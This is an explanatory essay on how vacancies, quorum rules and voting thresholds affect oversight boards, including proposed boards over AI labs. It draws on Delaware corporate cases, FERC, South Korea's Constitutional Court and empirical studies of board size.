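# Designing oversight boards that stay stable when members leave

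## How an empty seat changes a board's power

An oversight board is a group with authority to review, approve or block what an organisation does. Company boards of directors are the most familiar kind. Regulatory commissions are another, and some artificial intelligence (AI) companies have added boards to oversee ethics or safety. Some recent proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, would let overseers do much more than advise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every leading laboratory admit an independent supervisor who could halt a large training run, the release of a very capable model, or the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment.

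Members of an oversight board will eventually resign, die, reach the end of their terms or be dismissed, and whoever appoints their successors may be slow to do so or may prefer to leave the seats empty. The effect on the board's power depends on its charter (the founding document) and bylaws (the internal rules), which set how many seats it has, how many members must attend and how many must agree. Some wordings let the remaining members decide everything, while others prevent them from deciding anything, even unanimously.

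### Seats, votes and terms

A board's authorized seats are all the seats its rules provide for, filled or not. Its sitting members are the people who hold those seats, and a vacancy is an empty seat. South Korea's Constitutional Court has nine authorized seats. When three justices retired in October 2024 without replacements, it had six sitting members and three vacancies.

A quorum is the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas in the United States, has five seats and a quorum of three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. By default, members without a quorum may keep talking but may not conduct substantive business, according to Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a digest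 of the best-known American manual on running meetings.

A simple majority is more than half the votes cast, so 9 votes out of 17 carry a motion. Robert's Rules of Order points out that the common phrase "50 per cent plus one" is wrong, because half of 17 plus one is nine and a half, and 9 votes would then lose. A supermajority is any required share larger than a simple majority, most often two thirds. Fractions round up, so two thirds of 101 votes is 68. Rounding matters a good deal on small boards, where two thirds comes to six for both eight people and nine.

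A board of six that splits three to three is deadlocked, because neither side has enough votes to decide. Some bodies break ties with a casting vote, an extra vote given to one person. The Speaker of Australia's House of Representatives, for example, votes only when there is a tie. The chair of a small board normally votes along with everyone else, so a board that wants a tie-breaker has to write one into its rules.

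A holdover rule lets a member whose term has ended keep serving until a successor arrives. Bylaws usually create one by setting a term of, for example, two years "and until" a successor is elected. Under Robert's Rules of Order, this wording means members can remove an officer early only through formal disciplinary proceedings. If the bylaws say "or until" instead, members can vote the officer out early.

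Staggered terms end in different years, so only part of a board is replaced at once. The company in *Roven v. Cotter*, a Delaware case, had thirteen directors in three classes, with one class elected each year for a three-year term. No single election could therefore change more than about a third of the board.

In a self-perpetuating body, sitting members choose new members. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may appear on Facebook and Instagram, has a committee that selects later members. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) favour this arrangement for the sake of independence, since a company that picks the successors can steer the board over time. This argument is good for a full board but weaker for a depleted one, where two or three remaining members may end up choosing all their colleagues.

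### A majority of what?

Every voting threshold is a fraction of a base. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, calls these the multiplier and the multiplicand, and argues that the choice of base matters at least as much as the choice of fraction, although scholars have mostly compared fractions. Vermeule's example is a body of 100 members with a quorum of 51. If the base is the members present and voting, a measure can pass with as few as 26 votes under a simple majority rule, or 34 under a two-thirds rule. If the base is the whole membership, a simple majority is 51 votes, so the vote must be unanimous when only a quorum attends.

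The base also determines the effect of an absence. Suppose that 40 of the 100 members vote yes, 20 vote no, and 40 are absent or abstain. If the base is the members who vote, the measure passes, even under a two-thirds rule. But a majority of the whole membership is 51, so on that base the measure fails by 11 votes. Members who are absent or abstain then have the same effect as those who vote no, without having to oppose the measure openly.

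A board with vacancies can calculate its quorum or majority from three main numbers: authorized seats, sitting members, or members present. Delaware's company statute bases a full board's quorum on the total number of directors, but the default for board committees is a majority of directors "then serving", as The National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members “Then Serving”?* reported. The D.C. Code's *Quorum and voting* uses the fixed number of directors if a company has one, and uses the number in office only if a variable-size board has no prescribed number. Meta's Oversight Board decides by a majority of members present. Schuett and colleagues note that on a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, while a majority of those present is four if seven attend.

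If a rule doesn't say whether a majority is counted from all members, those present or those voting, a court has to decide. The constitution of Alabama requires "a majority of each house" to vote for a bill, and Vermeule quotes a judge who found three possible meanings in the phrase. In a House of 105 members, a bill could need 53 votes if all members count, or 27 if only those present count and a bare quorum of 53 attends. If only those voting count, a bill could pass that same quorum with ten votes in favor and five against, while the other 38 members don't vote.

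A voting threshold based on all seats is hardest to meet when seats are vacant or members are disqualified. In *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh* (1983), five of the eight available judges on a federal appeals court voted to have the full court hear the case. The request failed because it needed a majority of the court's ten judgeships, and five is only half.

### Nine seats, counted down

Under the ordinary rule for companies, which is also the default in the Delaware Code, a majority of seats is a quorum, and a majority of the members present decides. On a nine-seat board, five members make a quorum, and three of those five can bind the whole board. If the bylaws lower the quorum to one third of the seats, three members can meet and two of them can decide.

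If a nine-seat board requires a two-thirds vote of its authorized seats, a decision takes six votes no matter how many seats are empty. With nine sitting members, four must object to block a decision. With seven, two are enough. With six, each member has a veto, and with five, nothing can pass even if all five agree. If the board instead requires two thirds of its sitting members, the number of votes needed falls as members leave. The board can still act, but once it is down to three members, two votes decide.

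| Sitting members | Majority of those present, quorum of five | Majority of those present, quorum of three | Two thirds of authorized seats | Two thirds of sitting members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 (all) | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | impossible | 4 |
| 4 | impossible | 2 | impossible | 3 |
| 3 | impossible | 2 | impossible | 2 |
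| 2 | impossible | impossible | impossible | 2 |
| 1 | impossible | impossible | impossible | 1 |

Each figure is the smallest number of votes that can produce a valid decision. The second and third columns assume that only a quorum attends; if all nine members attend, a majority of those present is five. The last two columns assume no separate quorum requirement.

South Korea's Constitutional Court needs six votes to remove a president and, by statute, seven justices to hear a case. When parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024, only six justices were sitting. The court had already suspended its quorum rule so that it could keep working, but the six-vote requirement remained. Victor Cha and Ellen Kim observed in CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment* that one dissent would therefore have put Yoon back in office. They also saw a reason for Yoon's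 side to delay. Two more justices' terms would end in April 2025, which could leave only four justices, too few to remove him.

The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint justices that December, according to I-CONnect's *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea*. Two new justices took their seats in early January, as reported in The Korea Times' *Eight-member bench of Constitutional Court to expedite Yoon's impeachment trial* (2025). With eight members, it took three dissents to block removal instead of one, even though nobody had changed the voting rule or any justice's mind.

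### Capture and paralysis

These counts give "capture" and "paralysis" fairly exact meanings. Capture is control of a board by the people it should oversee, or by one faction or outside interest. The smallest number of members whose votes bind the board is a rough measure of its exposure to capture. Paralysis is a board's inability to make valid decisions because it lacks a quorum or is deadlocked. The corresponding measure is the number of departures that would cause paralysis.

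The nine-seat board faces a trade-off between resisting capture and surviving departures. If decisions need two thirds of authorized seats, anyone who wants to control the board must win over six people, but four departures paralyse it. Under the ordinary company rule, with its quorum of five, three people can control the board, and five departures paralyse it. Lowering the quorum to three lets the board survive six departures, but two people may then be enough to control it. If decisions need two thirds of sitting members, the board can act until all nine have left. Controlling it takes six votes when the board is full, but fewer as members leave.

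On a nine-member board split five to four, the four can block a measure but cannot pass one, whether the two-thirds rule counts sitting members or authorized seats. Suppose three of the five then resign. If the rule counts sitting members, four votes out of six are now enough, and the former minority controls the board. If it counts authorized seats, a measure still needs six votes, so all six remaining members must agree. Counting sitting members therefore gives a faction a reason to drive out its opponents, while counting authorized seats gives anyone who prefers inaction a reason to drive members out.

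When a board has exactly five members left and a quorum of five, any one of them can prevent a decision by not attending, even without leaving the board. Absences can also help a minority win. Vermeule imagines 51 of 100 members attending and a measure passing by 26 to 25, although the full body would have rejected it by 74 to 26. Requiring a majority of the whole membership prevents this but, as Vermeule concedes, does not stop a minority that only wants to obstruct.

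High thresholds can also paralyse a body with no vacancies. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules (2026)* modelled voting in a polarised parliament with a two-thirds requirement and found that approvals fell almost to zero once the number of independent members passed a certain point. The result transfers only loosely to a small expert board, but designers of oversight boards tend to look for independent-minded members. Schuett and colleagues similarly warn that too high a majority or quorum may bias an AI ethics board towards inaction.

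### Power to stop and power to approve

Whether a board's inaction is dangerous depends on what happens by default. Suppose an AI company wants to release a model, and a nine-seat board that needs six votes to act has only five members left. If the board holds a veto, the release goes ahead even if all five object. If the company needs the board's approval, it cannot release the model even if all five are in favour. The vacancies help the company in the first case and opponents of release in the second. A company therefore has an interest in keeping seats empty if it faces a veto and in filling them if it needs approval.

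FERC has both kinds of power, and it lost the use of both on 3 February 2017, when Norman Bay's resignation left it with two commissioners, one short of a quorum. President Trump had replaced Bay as chair nine days earlier. Natural gas pipelines cannot be built without a certificate from the commission, so those applications had to wait. The Congressional Research Service counted almost 60 major pipeline projects pending. By contrast, when a utility files a new electricity or gas rate, the rate takes effect if the commission does not act in time. Customers then have no refund protection, and objectors have no right of appeal. Anticipating this, the commissioners authorized staff to suspend such filings while they still had a quorum. FERC (2017) announced that this authority would lapse no later than 14 days after a quorum returned.

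A tie can have the same effect as a missing quorum. In 2021 a group of utilities asked FERC to accept a new electricity market covering parts of ten southeastern states. The four commissioners in office split two to two, so the market took effect "by operation of law", according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023). Until Congress changed the law in 2018, a deadlock at FERC did not count as a decision that anyone could appeal. The change allowed opponents of the market to go to court, where they won a partial victory. It also requires each commissioner to put reasons on the record when the commission fails to act.

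Designers can choose which side an empty seat favours. A proposal in I-CONnect's *South Korea's Impeachment Tests a Blueprint for Constitutional Repair* would keep the Korean court's six-vote threshold but require six justices to reject an impeachment instead of six to confirm it. Vacancies would then count against the president. The argument for this is that two thirds of parliament has already voted to impeach. But parliament also selects three of the justices, so it could gain by leaving those seats empty.

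A board can also let any single member stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the poll before a rocket launch, in which the controllers answer in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. On a nine-seat board with that rule, the one member left after eight vacancies could still stop a release. To capture such a board, a company that wants to release its model must win over every sitting member, though each vacancy leaves it one fewer to persuade. The drawback is that any one member can hold up the company, for good reasons or bad. The board's rules must also specify how to treat an empty seat in the poll.

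The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily a board can repair them. An approval board that regains its quorum after a month can review the release it left waiting, a month late. If a veto board loses its quorum for a month, the company may in the meantime publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that allow anyone to run it, and no later vote can reverse that.

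## Delaware law when directors are missing

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each run their business through a Delaware public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit, controls OpenAI's corporation. Delaware's company statute therefore sets the rules on quorum, vacancies and removal where the companies' charters and bylaws do not set them. The state's Court of Chancery, whose judges hear business cases without a jury, decides most disputes over these rules.

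Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* sets the default quorum at a majority of seats and lets the bylaws lower it to as little as one third, which is one director on a three-seat board. A holdover rule in the same subsection prevents a seat from becoming vacant just because a director's term ends. Delaware boards lose members through resignation, death or removal.

Section 141(k) lets shareholders remove a director by majority vote without giving a reason. But if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If one class of shares elects a particular director, only that class can remove the director without cause. The subsection doesn't give directors the power to remove one another.

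### A last director and 25 million shares

Applied Energetics, an Arizona company, developed laser and anti-mine technology for the American military until it lost its government contracts. It cut its board from six seats to three in 2012 and suspended its business two years later. One of the three directors resigned in early 2015. Another, Levy, left on 10 February 2016 after disagreeing with the third, George Farley, who wanted to revive the company and pay himself and Levy in shares. Farley, the only remaining director, asked at least six people to join the board, but they all declined.

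Five days after Levy left, Farley signed a "Written Consent of Board of Directors" as the board's only member. In it he granted himself 20 million shares for past services, priced at a tenth of a cent each, and another 33 million to a scientist, a law firm and two others. In March he awarded himself 5 million more as the only member of a compensation committee that the board had suspended in 2012. He also set his salary at $150,000 a year, payable when the company had the money. These grants, and another to the company's patent lawyers, raised the number of shares from about 92 million to 155 million. Farley's 25 million were roughly 16 per cent of the new total.

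*Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020), a Court of Chancery decision, held that the shares and the salary were invalid. A three-seat board needs two directors for a quorum, so Farley could not act at a meeting. He argued that he did not need a meeting, because section 141(f) lets a board act without one if all its members consent in writing, and he was the only member.

Laster rejected this reading. Section 141(f) covers only actions that a board could take at a meeting, so enough directors must sign to make a quorum. Otherwise, the remaining directors on any board could avoid the quorum rule by agreeing with one another, and the statute would not need to specifically allow them to fill vacancies. Laster also reasoned that meetings exist so that directors can hear each other's arguments before they decide. Written consent saves time when all the directors already agree, but a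 lone director has no one to consult.

Farley's lawyers also argued that the company had changed its bylaws by its conduct, either shrinking the board to one seat or lowering the quorum to one third. The board could lawfully have lowered the quorum while it still had two members. Once Farley was the only director, he could not amend the bylaws, formally or by conduct. The shareholders could have amended them, but they had only failed to object, and the judge did not treat that as consent.

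The defect went unnoticed for more than two years. Farley's lawyers had told him that his paperwork would be in order if the board consisted of only one person, and he replied that he was the only member. He and his lawyers were counting sitting members, but the quorum depends on the number of seats. Two law firms then gave opinions supporting the share issue. Shareholders sued Farley in January 2017, a rival group removed him in March 2018 with the written consent of holders of 58 per cent of the shares, and the new board sued him that July. None of them argued at first that he had lacked the power to act alone. In January 2019, almost three years after he issued the shares, the court found that he probably had lacked it.

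### Filling seats without a quorum

Farley's one power was to appoint other directors. Under section 223 of the Delaware Code, a majority of the directors still in office may fill vacancies, even if they are too few for a quorum, and a sole remaining director may do so alone. A charter or bylaw can change this. If one of the people Farley approached had accepted, the board would have had its quorum of two and could have voted on his plans, although a court could still have examined whether his pay was fair.

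This power doesn't extend to changing the number of seats. Reder (2021), in *Chancery Court Employs Context-Driven Analysis in Adopting Nuanced Interpretations of DGCL Provisions*, explains a later ruling by the same judge in a dispute over Stream TV Networks. In a footnote, the judge imagined a five-seat board with two sitting directors, one short of the quorum of three, who want to bring in four outsiders. The two may fill the three vacancies, but they may not create a sixth seat for the fourth outsider. Once the vacancies are filled, the full board of five can add that seat.

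The remaining directors also may not reduce the number of seats, and this ban matters more for preventing capture. Without it, two remaining directors could cut a five-seat board to two seats and become a full board with all the old board's powers, and Farley could have made himself a lawful board of one. The ban keeps the quorum rule effective when directors leave.

The judge read "newly created directorships" in Section 223 as letting directors fill seats they validly created, not as letting a depleted board enlarge itself. Suppose a full three-seat board votes to expand to seven seats. The quorum rises to four, which the three directors no longer meet, but they may still fill the new seats.

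The footnote was not essential to the decision, because Stream's board had two seats and both were filled. The Delaware Supreme Court later overturned the ruling for a different reason: the company's charter required a vote by one class of shareholders before the company could transfer its assets. However, *Farley* rests on the same understanding of section 223 and treats it as settled law that a board below quorum can fill vacancies and do little else. The main exceptions are for emergencies, when a board may adopt temporary bylaws without a quorum and may let whoever attends count as a quorum.

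Letting the remaining directors fill vacant seats avoids paralysis but carries some risk of capture, so the statute provides a partial check. If the directors in office made up less than a majority of the whole board when they filled the seats, holders of at least 10 per cent of the voting shares can ask the court to order an election to replace the people chosen.

A director who plans to leave can also limit the danger by setting a later date for the resignation to take effect. By default, section 223(d) lets that director vote on a successor, who takes the seat on that date. Levy resigned with immediate effect, which left the choice of a replacement to Farley alone. If Levy had set a later date, the two would have had to agree on one. If every director leaves, any officer or shareholder may call a shareholders' meeting or ask the court to order an election.

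### Four against four

A full board can also be unable to act. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, had eight directors in early 2022. Four sided with the chief executive, Eileen Drake, and four with the executive chairman, Warren Lichtenstein, and each side wanted to replace the other at the next shareholder election. Drake's side used the company's name and resources in the contest, for example by issuing a press release that the full board had not approved.

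In *In re Aerojet Rocketdyne* (2022), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Court of Chancery held that neither half of the board could act in the company's name. The arithmetic is the same as in Farley's case. A board with eight seats needs five directors for a quorum, so four cannot hold a valid meeting on their own. If all eight attend, four votes are not a majority. The company had to stay neutral while the two sides campaigned for themselves. At the end of June, the shareholders elected Drake's candidates.

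Aerojet kept making engines while its board was deadlocked. A tied board cannot give new instructions, but officers keep the authority they already have, so a tie tends to favour the officers an oversight board is meant to restrain.

In some deadlocks, section 226 lets a shareholder ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian. The custodian normally keeps the business running rather than selling it off. If the board is divided, the shareholder must show that the directors cannot produce the required vote, that the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury, and that the shareholders cannot end the division themselves. Aerojet's shareholders could end their board's division by voting. The court may also appoint a custodian if the shareholders are too divided to elect successors, or if the company has abandoned its business without winding itself up.

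These conditions fit an oversight board poorly. They concern directors who disagree, but vacancies can leave a board unable to act even when its remaining members are unanimous. Section 226 also refers to injury to the company's business, so a release that endangered the public but made money might not qualify. Even if a custodian were appointed, their role would be to keep the business going rather than to review safety.

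Section 141(d) lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, which can prevent ties. Anthropic has its own tie-breaking rule. Weighted votes can also affect quorum, because the statute's references to a majority of directors then mean a majority of their votes. If one director on a five-seat board has five votes and the other four have one each, that director holds five of the nine votes and, on the statute's wording, can supply both the quorum and the majority alone.

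### What a court can repair, and how quickly

Farley's acts were invalid, but the court left for trial the question of whether it should validate them. Section 205 allows the Court of Chancery to validate a "defective corporate act", meaning something the company had the power to do but did not properly authorize. Laster reasoned that companies have the power to issue shares and pay their officers, and that a missing quorum is a fault in how they authorize those acts. He rejected the argument by Applied Energetics' new directors that a company without a quorum has no power to do anything.

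A court treats a refused approval differently from a forgotten one. In an earlier case, the ousted founder of View, who held most of its common shares, withdrew his consent to a financing, and the company went ahead anyway. The Court of Chancery held that View could not later repair the financing as if it had merely forgotten a step, because the founder had refused the approval it needed.

Because of this distinction, a board member who resigns in protest may leave a weaker legal barrier than one who stays and votes no. Levy had opposed issuing the shares. While he was a director, his opposition counted as a refusal, so Farley could not have asked a court to validate the issue. After he resigned, the only obstacle left was the missing quorum, which a court can excuse.

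A board can also ratify its own defective acts under section 204 of the Delaware Code, but it needs the quorum and votes that the original act required, so a sole remaining director can't use this procedure. That director could, however, fill the empty seats and then ask the new members to ratify the earlier acts, which would take effect from their original dates. The board can't ratify an act that nobody attempted at the time. Ratification cures the lack of authority, but an unfair or disloyal transaction can still be challenged. Opponents who receive proper notice generally have 120 days to contest a ratification, according to FindLaw's *Proceedings regarding validity of defective corporate acts and stock*.

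When there is a dispute over who the directors are, Section 225 lets a shareholder or director ask the court to decide whether an appointment, removal or resignation was valid. Outsiders who dealt with the company in the meantime have some protection. In the Stream case, the judge thought that even if the brothers who ran the company had appointed its new directors improperly, the new directors had probably acted as directors in fact, and their decisions would bind the company in its dealings with others. An AI company's business partner might likewise be able to rely on a board's approval even if the board's membership later turned out to be invalid.

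The time courts took to rule varied widely. In Aerojet's case, with a shareholder election approaching, the court issued a temporary order within weeks and its final ruling about four months after the suit began. Stream sued in September 2020 and the court ruled on the competing requests for injunctions that December, but the reversal did not come until June 2022. Applied Energetics waited more than six months for an order that stopped Farley from transferring his shares and 25 months for the ruling that they were invalid, and validation was still undecided then.

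Such delays are tolerable for shares, which a court can freeze and later cancel, but would be too long for the release of a model's weights. A court could help only by issuing an order before the release, and someone with the right to sue would have to know about the plan in time.

These rules have changed little in recent years. As of mid-2026, section 141 had not been amended since 2020, and sections 223 and 226 had not been amended since 2010. Delaware did rewrite its conflict-of-interest rules in 2025. If most directors have a personal interest in a deal, they can now gain the statute's protection through the board only with approval from a committee of disinterested directors. The committee needs at least two members, so a sole remaining director cannot form one.

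### Nonprofits and trusts

Most of the statute also applies to nonstock corporations, the form that Delaware nonprofits commonly take. These have members instead of shareholders, and Justia's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) sets out the general rule that the statute's references to shareholders mean members. The default quorum is still a majority of seats, but section 141(j) removes the one-third minimum, so a nonprofit's charter could let two of nine directors, or even one, form a quorum. The charter may also replace much of the rest of section 141.

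Court validation is less available to nonstock corporations because the bill that created sections 204 and 205 (Delaware General Assembly, 2013) excluded them from both. In *Restoring Equity*, Bigler and Zeberkiewicz (2014) explain that the legislature designed the sections mainly to cure defects in shares. A nonprofit director who acted alone, as Farley did, would have to look for another way to make the decision valid.

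Sections 223 and 226 also apply to nonprofits, with members taking the place of shareholders. But in many charities the directors are the only members, or there are effectively no members. There may then be nobody outside the board with standing to remove a director, as Applied Energetics' shareholders removed Farley, or to seek a custodian under section 226. Anyone who does apply for a custodian for a charity must send a copy of the application to Delaware's Attorney General within a week, which at least alerts a public official who can take an interest in the charity's affairs.

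Section 141 governs directors, not trustees, so the trust agreement and trust law mainly determine the number of trustees, their quorum and how they replace one another. The company statute does have a default for voting trusts, which hold shares in order to vote them. If the agreement doesn't specify how the trustees decide their vote, the majority decides, and if they split equally, the votes are divided equally too. For example, if four trustees with 100 votes split two to two, they would cast 50 votes each way, which would cancel out.

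A trust may hold shares that let it elect directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. By default under section 223, when a director elected by one class of shares leaves, only the remaining directors elected by that class can fill the vacancy. If the last of them leaves, the rest of the board cannot appoint replacements under that section, and the seats stay empty until the trustees vote to fill them.

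## What studies of company boards have measured

Extra seats protect a board against both capture and paralysis. Under the ordinary company rule, a twelve-seat board can no longer act after six unfilled departures, and four members can bind it when only a quorum attends. A sixteen-seat board can no longer act after eight, and five members are needed to bind it. This arithmetic favors the largest possible board, but it leaves out the drawbacks of extra seats, which economists have spent three decades trying to measure. They have also studied what happens to companies when directors leave, and when a chief executive's own appointees replace them.

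Most of this research uses two numbers to assess boards, return on assets and Tobin's Q. Return on assets is a company's yearly profit as a percentage of the value of everything it owns. Tobin's Q is the market value of a company, including its debts, divided by the value of its assets in the accounts. A Q of 1.35 means that the first value is 35 per cent higher than the second. Neither number measures safety or independence, and a board that stopped a profitable but dangerous product would probably lower both numbers. Nearly all the companies in these samples had boards that could act, so the research provides little evidence about paralysed boards.

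### Small boards and company value

*Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996) compared 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Those with larger boards had a lower Tobin's Q, even after Yermack allowed for company size, industry, growth opportunities and the shares that insiders held. An earlier version with 792 companies, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, found that Tobin's Q fell as boards grew from four to ten directors, and that seats beyond the tenth made little difference.

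Few of Yermack's companies had fewer than six directors. In *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms*, Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998) studied 879 Finnish companies with median assets of about $800,000 and a median board of three members. They compared each company's return on assets with the median for its industry, and found that returns fell as boards grew from two members to six. Only 56 companies had seven or more directors, too few to show much about boards of that size. The correlation was also weak, with board size alone accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in returns.

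A company that is doing badly might add directors, which would produce the same pattern even if large boards did no harm. Eisenberg and colleagues checked this for the 423 companies with earlier records. Companies with poor returns later lost more directors but also appointed more, so their boards stayed about the same size.

The Finnish result also bears on why large boards might do worse. One common explanation is that directors on a large board speak less candidly about the chief executive, who then dominates them. This should matter less in small private companies, where the managers are usually the owners. Another explanation is that larger groups have more trouble communicating and agreeing, which would also affect an oversight board. But Eisenberg and colleagues suggested a third possibility. A growing Finnish company often gives a board seat to its bank, and a banker who wants the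 loan repaid may oppose risky projects. If that explains the lower returns, they were caused by who joined the board rather than by its size.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) doubted that one board size could suit every company. In *Boards*, they found a U-shaped relation between board size and Tobin's Q, which was highest at companies with very small or very large boards. The relation took this shape because Tobin's Q rose with board size among complex companies, which need more advice, and fell among simple ones. Outside directors accounted for the pattern.

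Loughran, McDonald and Yang divided company complexity into types, counting 53 words such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives" in American companies' annual reports (summarised in *Board Size and Firm Complexity*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Their data covered more than 75,000 company-years from 1995 to 2022. Companies with complicated accounting, foreign business or organisational structures tended to have larger boards, while those with complicated finances or legal troubles tended to have smaller ones. Companies with larger boards had lower value on average, but the relation was more favourable where a company needed broad advice and less favourable where its finances were complex. The researchers suggest that small groups are better suited to closely monitoring specialised, confidential matters, while advice benefits from a wider range of people.

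The members of an AI oversight board would have to understand biology, computer security and machine learning, and also examine confidential test results and reach a decision. If Loughran and his colleagues are right, a small deciding board with a wider circle of advisers would fit better than a large board that both advises and decides. However, word counts are a crude measure of what a company needs, and none of the companies in the sample was chosen for having a safety board.

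All these correlations share the weakness that companies choose their own boards. A chief executive with good results can bargain for a friendlier board, and a company in trouble may have to accept more outsiders, so performance affects the board as well as the board affecting performance. Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, examined this problem with data on 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003. Using the standard methods, they found the usual association between larger boards and worse performance. When they added past performance to the simplest version of the calculation, the estimated effects of board size and board independence both fell by more than 90 per cent and became indistinguishable from zero.

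Wintoki and colleagues then used variation in each company's earlier board structure and performance, which current events could not have influenced, to separate cause from effect. Again they found no significant effect of board structure on performance. The method can miss real effects, because a company's distant past may predict its present board only weakly. It also assumes that no unmeasured, changing factor drives both the board and the company's performance. Wintoki and colleagues regard natural experiments, in which something outside the company changes its board, as the better test.

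### Four extra seats in Germany

German law provides such an experiment. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers, monitors them and can require its consent for major transactions. The supervisory board is therefore closer to an oversight body than an American board of directors is. Since 1976 the law has tied its minimum size to the company's workforce in Germany. Companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany need 12 supervisory directors, those with more than 10,000 need 16, and those with more than 20,000 need 20.

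*Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) concentrated on the step at 10,000 employees. A company with 9,900 employees should closely resemble one with 10,100, except that the law requires the larger company to have four more directors. On both sides of this step, employees and shareholders each have half the seats, and the chair typically has a casting vote. The step at 2,000 was unsuitable because companies that cross it must also give employees half the seats instead of a third. Too few companies were near the step at 20,000 to compare.

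The study's main sample was 67 companies with between 7,500 and 12,500 German employees, observed from 1987 to 2016. The researchers plotted each company's return on assets against its workforce two years earlier, to allow time for the board to change and for that change to affect returns. They then fitted one line to the companies below 10,000 employees and another to those above, and measured the gap between the two lines at 10,000. This method, called regression discontinuity, removes any gradual effect of company size.

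The return on assets dropped by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points at the threshold, depending on the sample and controls. Tobin's Q, which could be calculated only for listed companies, dropped by about 0.2 from an average of 1.35. The average return on assets was 7 per cent, so the estimates imply that the rule reduced companies' returns by a third to a half. That is a surprisingly large effect for four extra directors, so there is reason to examine the checks closely.

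Several of the checks supported the result. The researchers repeated the test at eight workforce sizes where the law changes nothing, such as 8,000 and 13,000 employees, and found no significant drop at any of them. Companies did not cluster just below 10,000 employees, so there was no sign that managers who dislike large boards were spoiling the comparison by keeping their workforce under the threshold. Companies just below the threshold also did not employ unusually many people abroad or have unusually high assets per worker.

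The threshold only partly determined board size, however. Among companies below it, 40 per cent already had 16 or more directors, and among those above it, 11 per cent had fewer. Being above the threshold raised the chance of having a large board by only 33 to 42 percentage points. When Jenter and colleagues adjusted for this in a wider sample, they estimated that a large board itself reduced the return on assets by 4.9 to 6.2 percentage points. If accurate, that would eliminate most of an average company's return, but they warn that the sample is too small for the estimate to be reliable.

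They also compared 38 listed companies that had more than 10,000 employees in 1975 with 38 that had fewer, before and after the law took effect. Between 1975 and 1978, the median board grew from 13 to 20 members among the larger companies and from 9 to 12 among the smaller ones. The two groups' returns had moved in parallel before the law. Afterwards, the larger companies' returns fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points relative to the others. Tobin's Q fell by 0.04 to 0.10, but this was statistically significant only when the researchers compared two years on each side rather than three. Companies had little time to shrink their workforces to avoid the law, so managers gaming the threshold is unlikely to explain these results.

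When the researchers followed individual companies across the 10,000 line, however, returns fell by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. When they left out every company that had crossed within the past three years, the drop grew to between 3.7 and 6.3 points. They conclude that large boards do lasting harm, beyond the disruption of adding new people. The figures could also reflect some lasting difference between companies on either side of the line that has nothing to do with their boards.

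It is less clear what the extra directors did wrong. Profit margins were about three points lower at companies above the threshold, which may reflect weaker control of costs. Investors also reacted worse when these companies announced acquisitions, by 1.5 to 3.2 points over five trading days. But the larger boards did not dismiss chief executives less often or pay managers more, so by those measures they monitored management as strictly as smaller boards did. Directors who joined after a company crossed the threshold were more likely to hold three or more board seats and less likely to have executive experience, but these differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

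The acquisition result is the most relevant to an oversight body. An acquisition is large, hard to reverse and usually needs the supervisory board's consent, and the release of a powerful model might similarly need an AI board's consent. If boards of sixteen approve worse acquisitions than boards of twelve, they may also review releases less well. However, investors judged the acquisitions by their expected earnings, and a board that judges prices poorly can still judge danger well.

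The German evidence also covers only boards of twelve or more, at companies that the law pushed above the size many of them would have chosen, so it does not show whether nine members do better or worse than five. The Finnish and early American studies cover that range and found that smaller boards were correlated with better results, but Wintoki and his co-authors give good reason to doubt those correlations. American public companies, when free to choose, have settled on about nine seats. Jenter and his co-authors cite research showing that the average board shrank from 11 seats to 9 after the 1950s, even as companies grew. A designer could reasonably choose seven or nine seats so that the board can survive a few departures. Sixteen seats would give more protection, but the best available study found that the harm from boards that large is substantial, and filling vacancies quickly would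 give much of the same protection without that harm.

### When directors die or resign

The effect of a single departure is hard to measure because directors usually leave for a reason that may also affect the company. Sudden deaths avoid this problem. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, studied how share prices reacted to sudden deaths of American directors between 1994 and 2007. A draft of the paper (Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, 2008) describes how they searched more than 5,000 newspaper articles and 2,000 company filings for directors who had died. They kept heart attacks, strokes, accidents and other unexpected deaths, and left out cancer and other long illnesses, which investors might have known about.

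The published study covers the deaths of 229 directors, 108 of whom were independent, meaning they were not current or former employees and had no business dealings with the company. After an independent director died, the company's share price fell by 0.85 per cent on average. HKUST (2011), a Hong Kong university, calculated in a summary of the research that this is a loss of about $35 million at an average company value of $4 billion.

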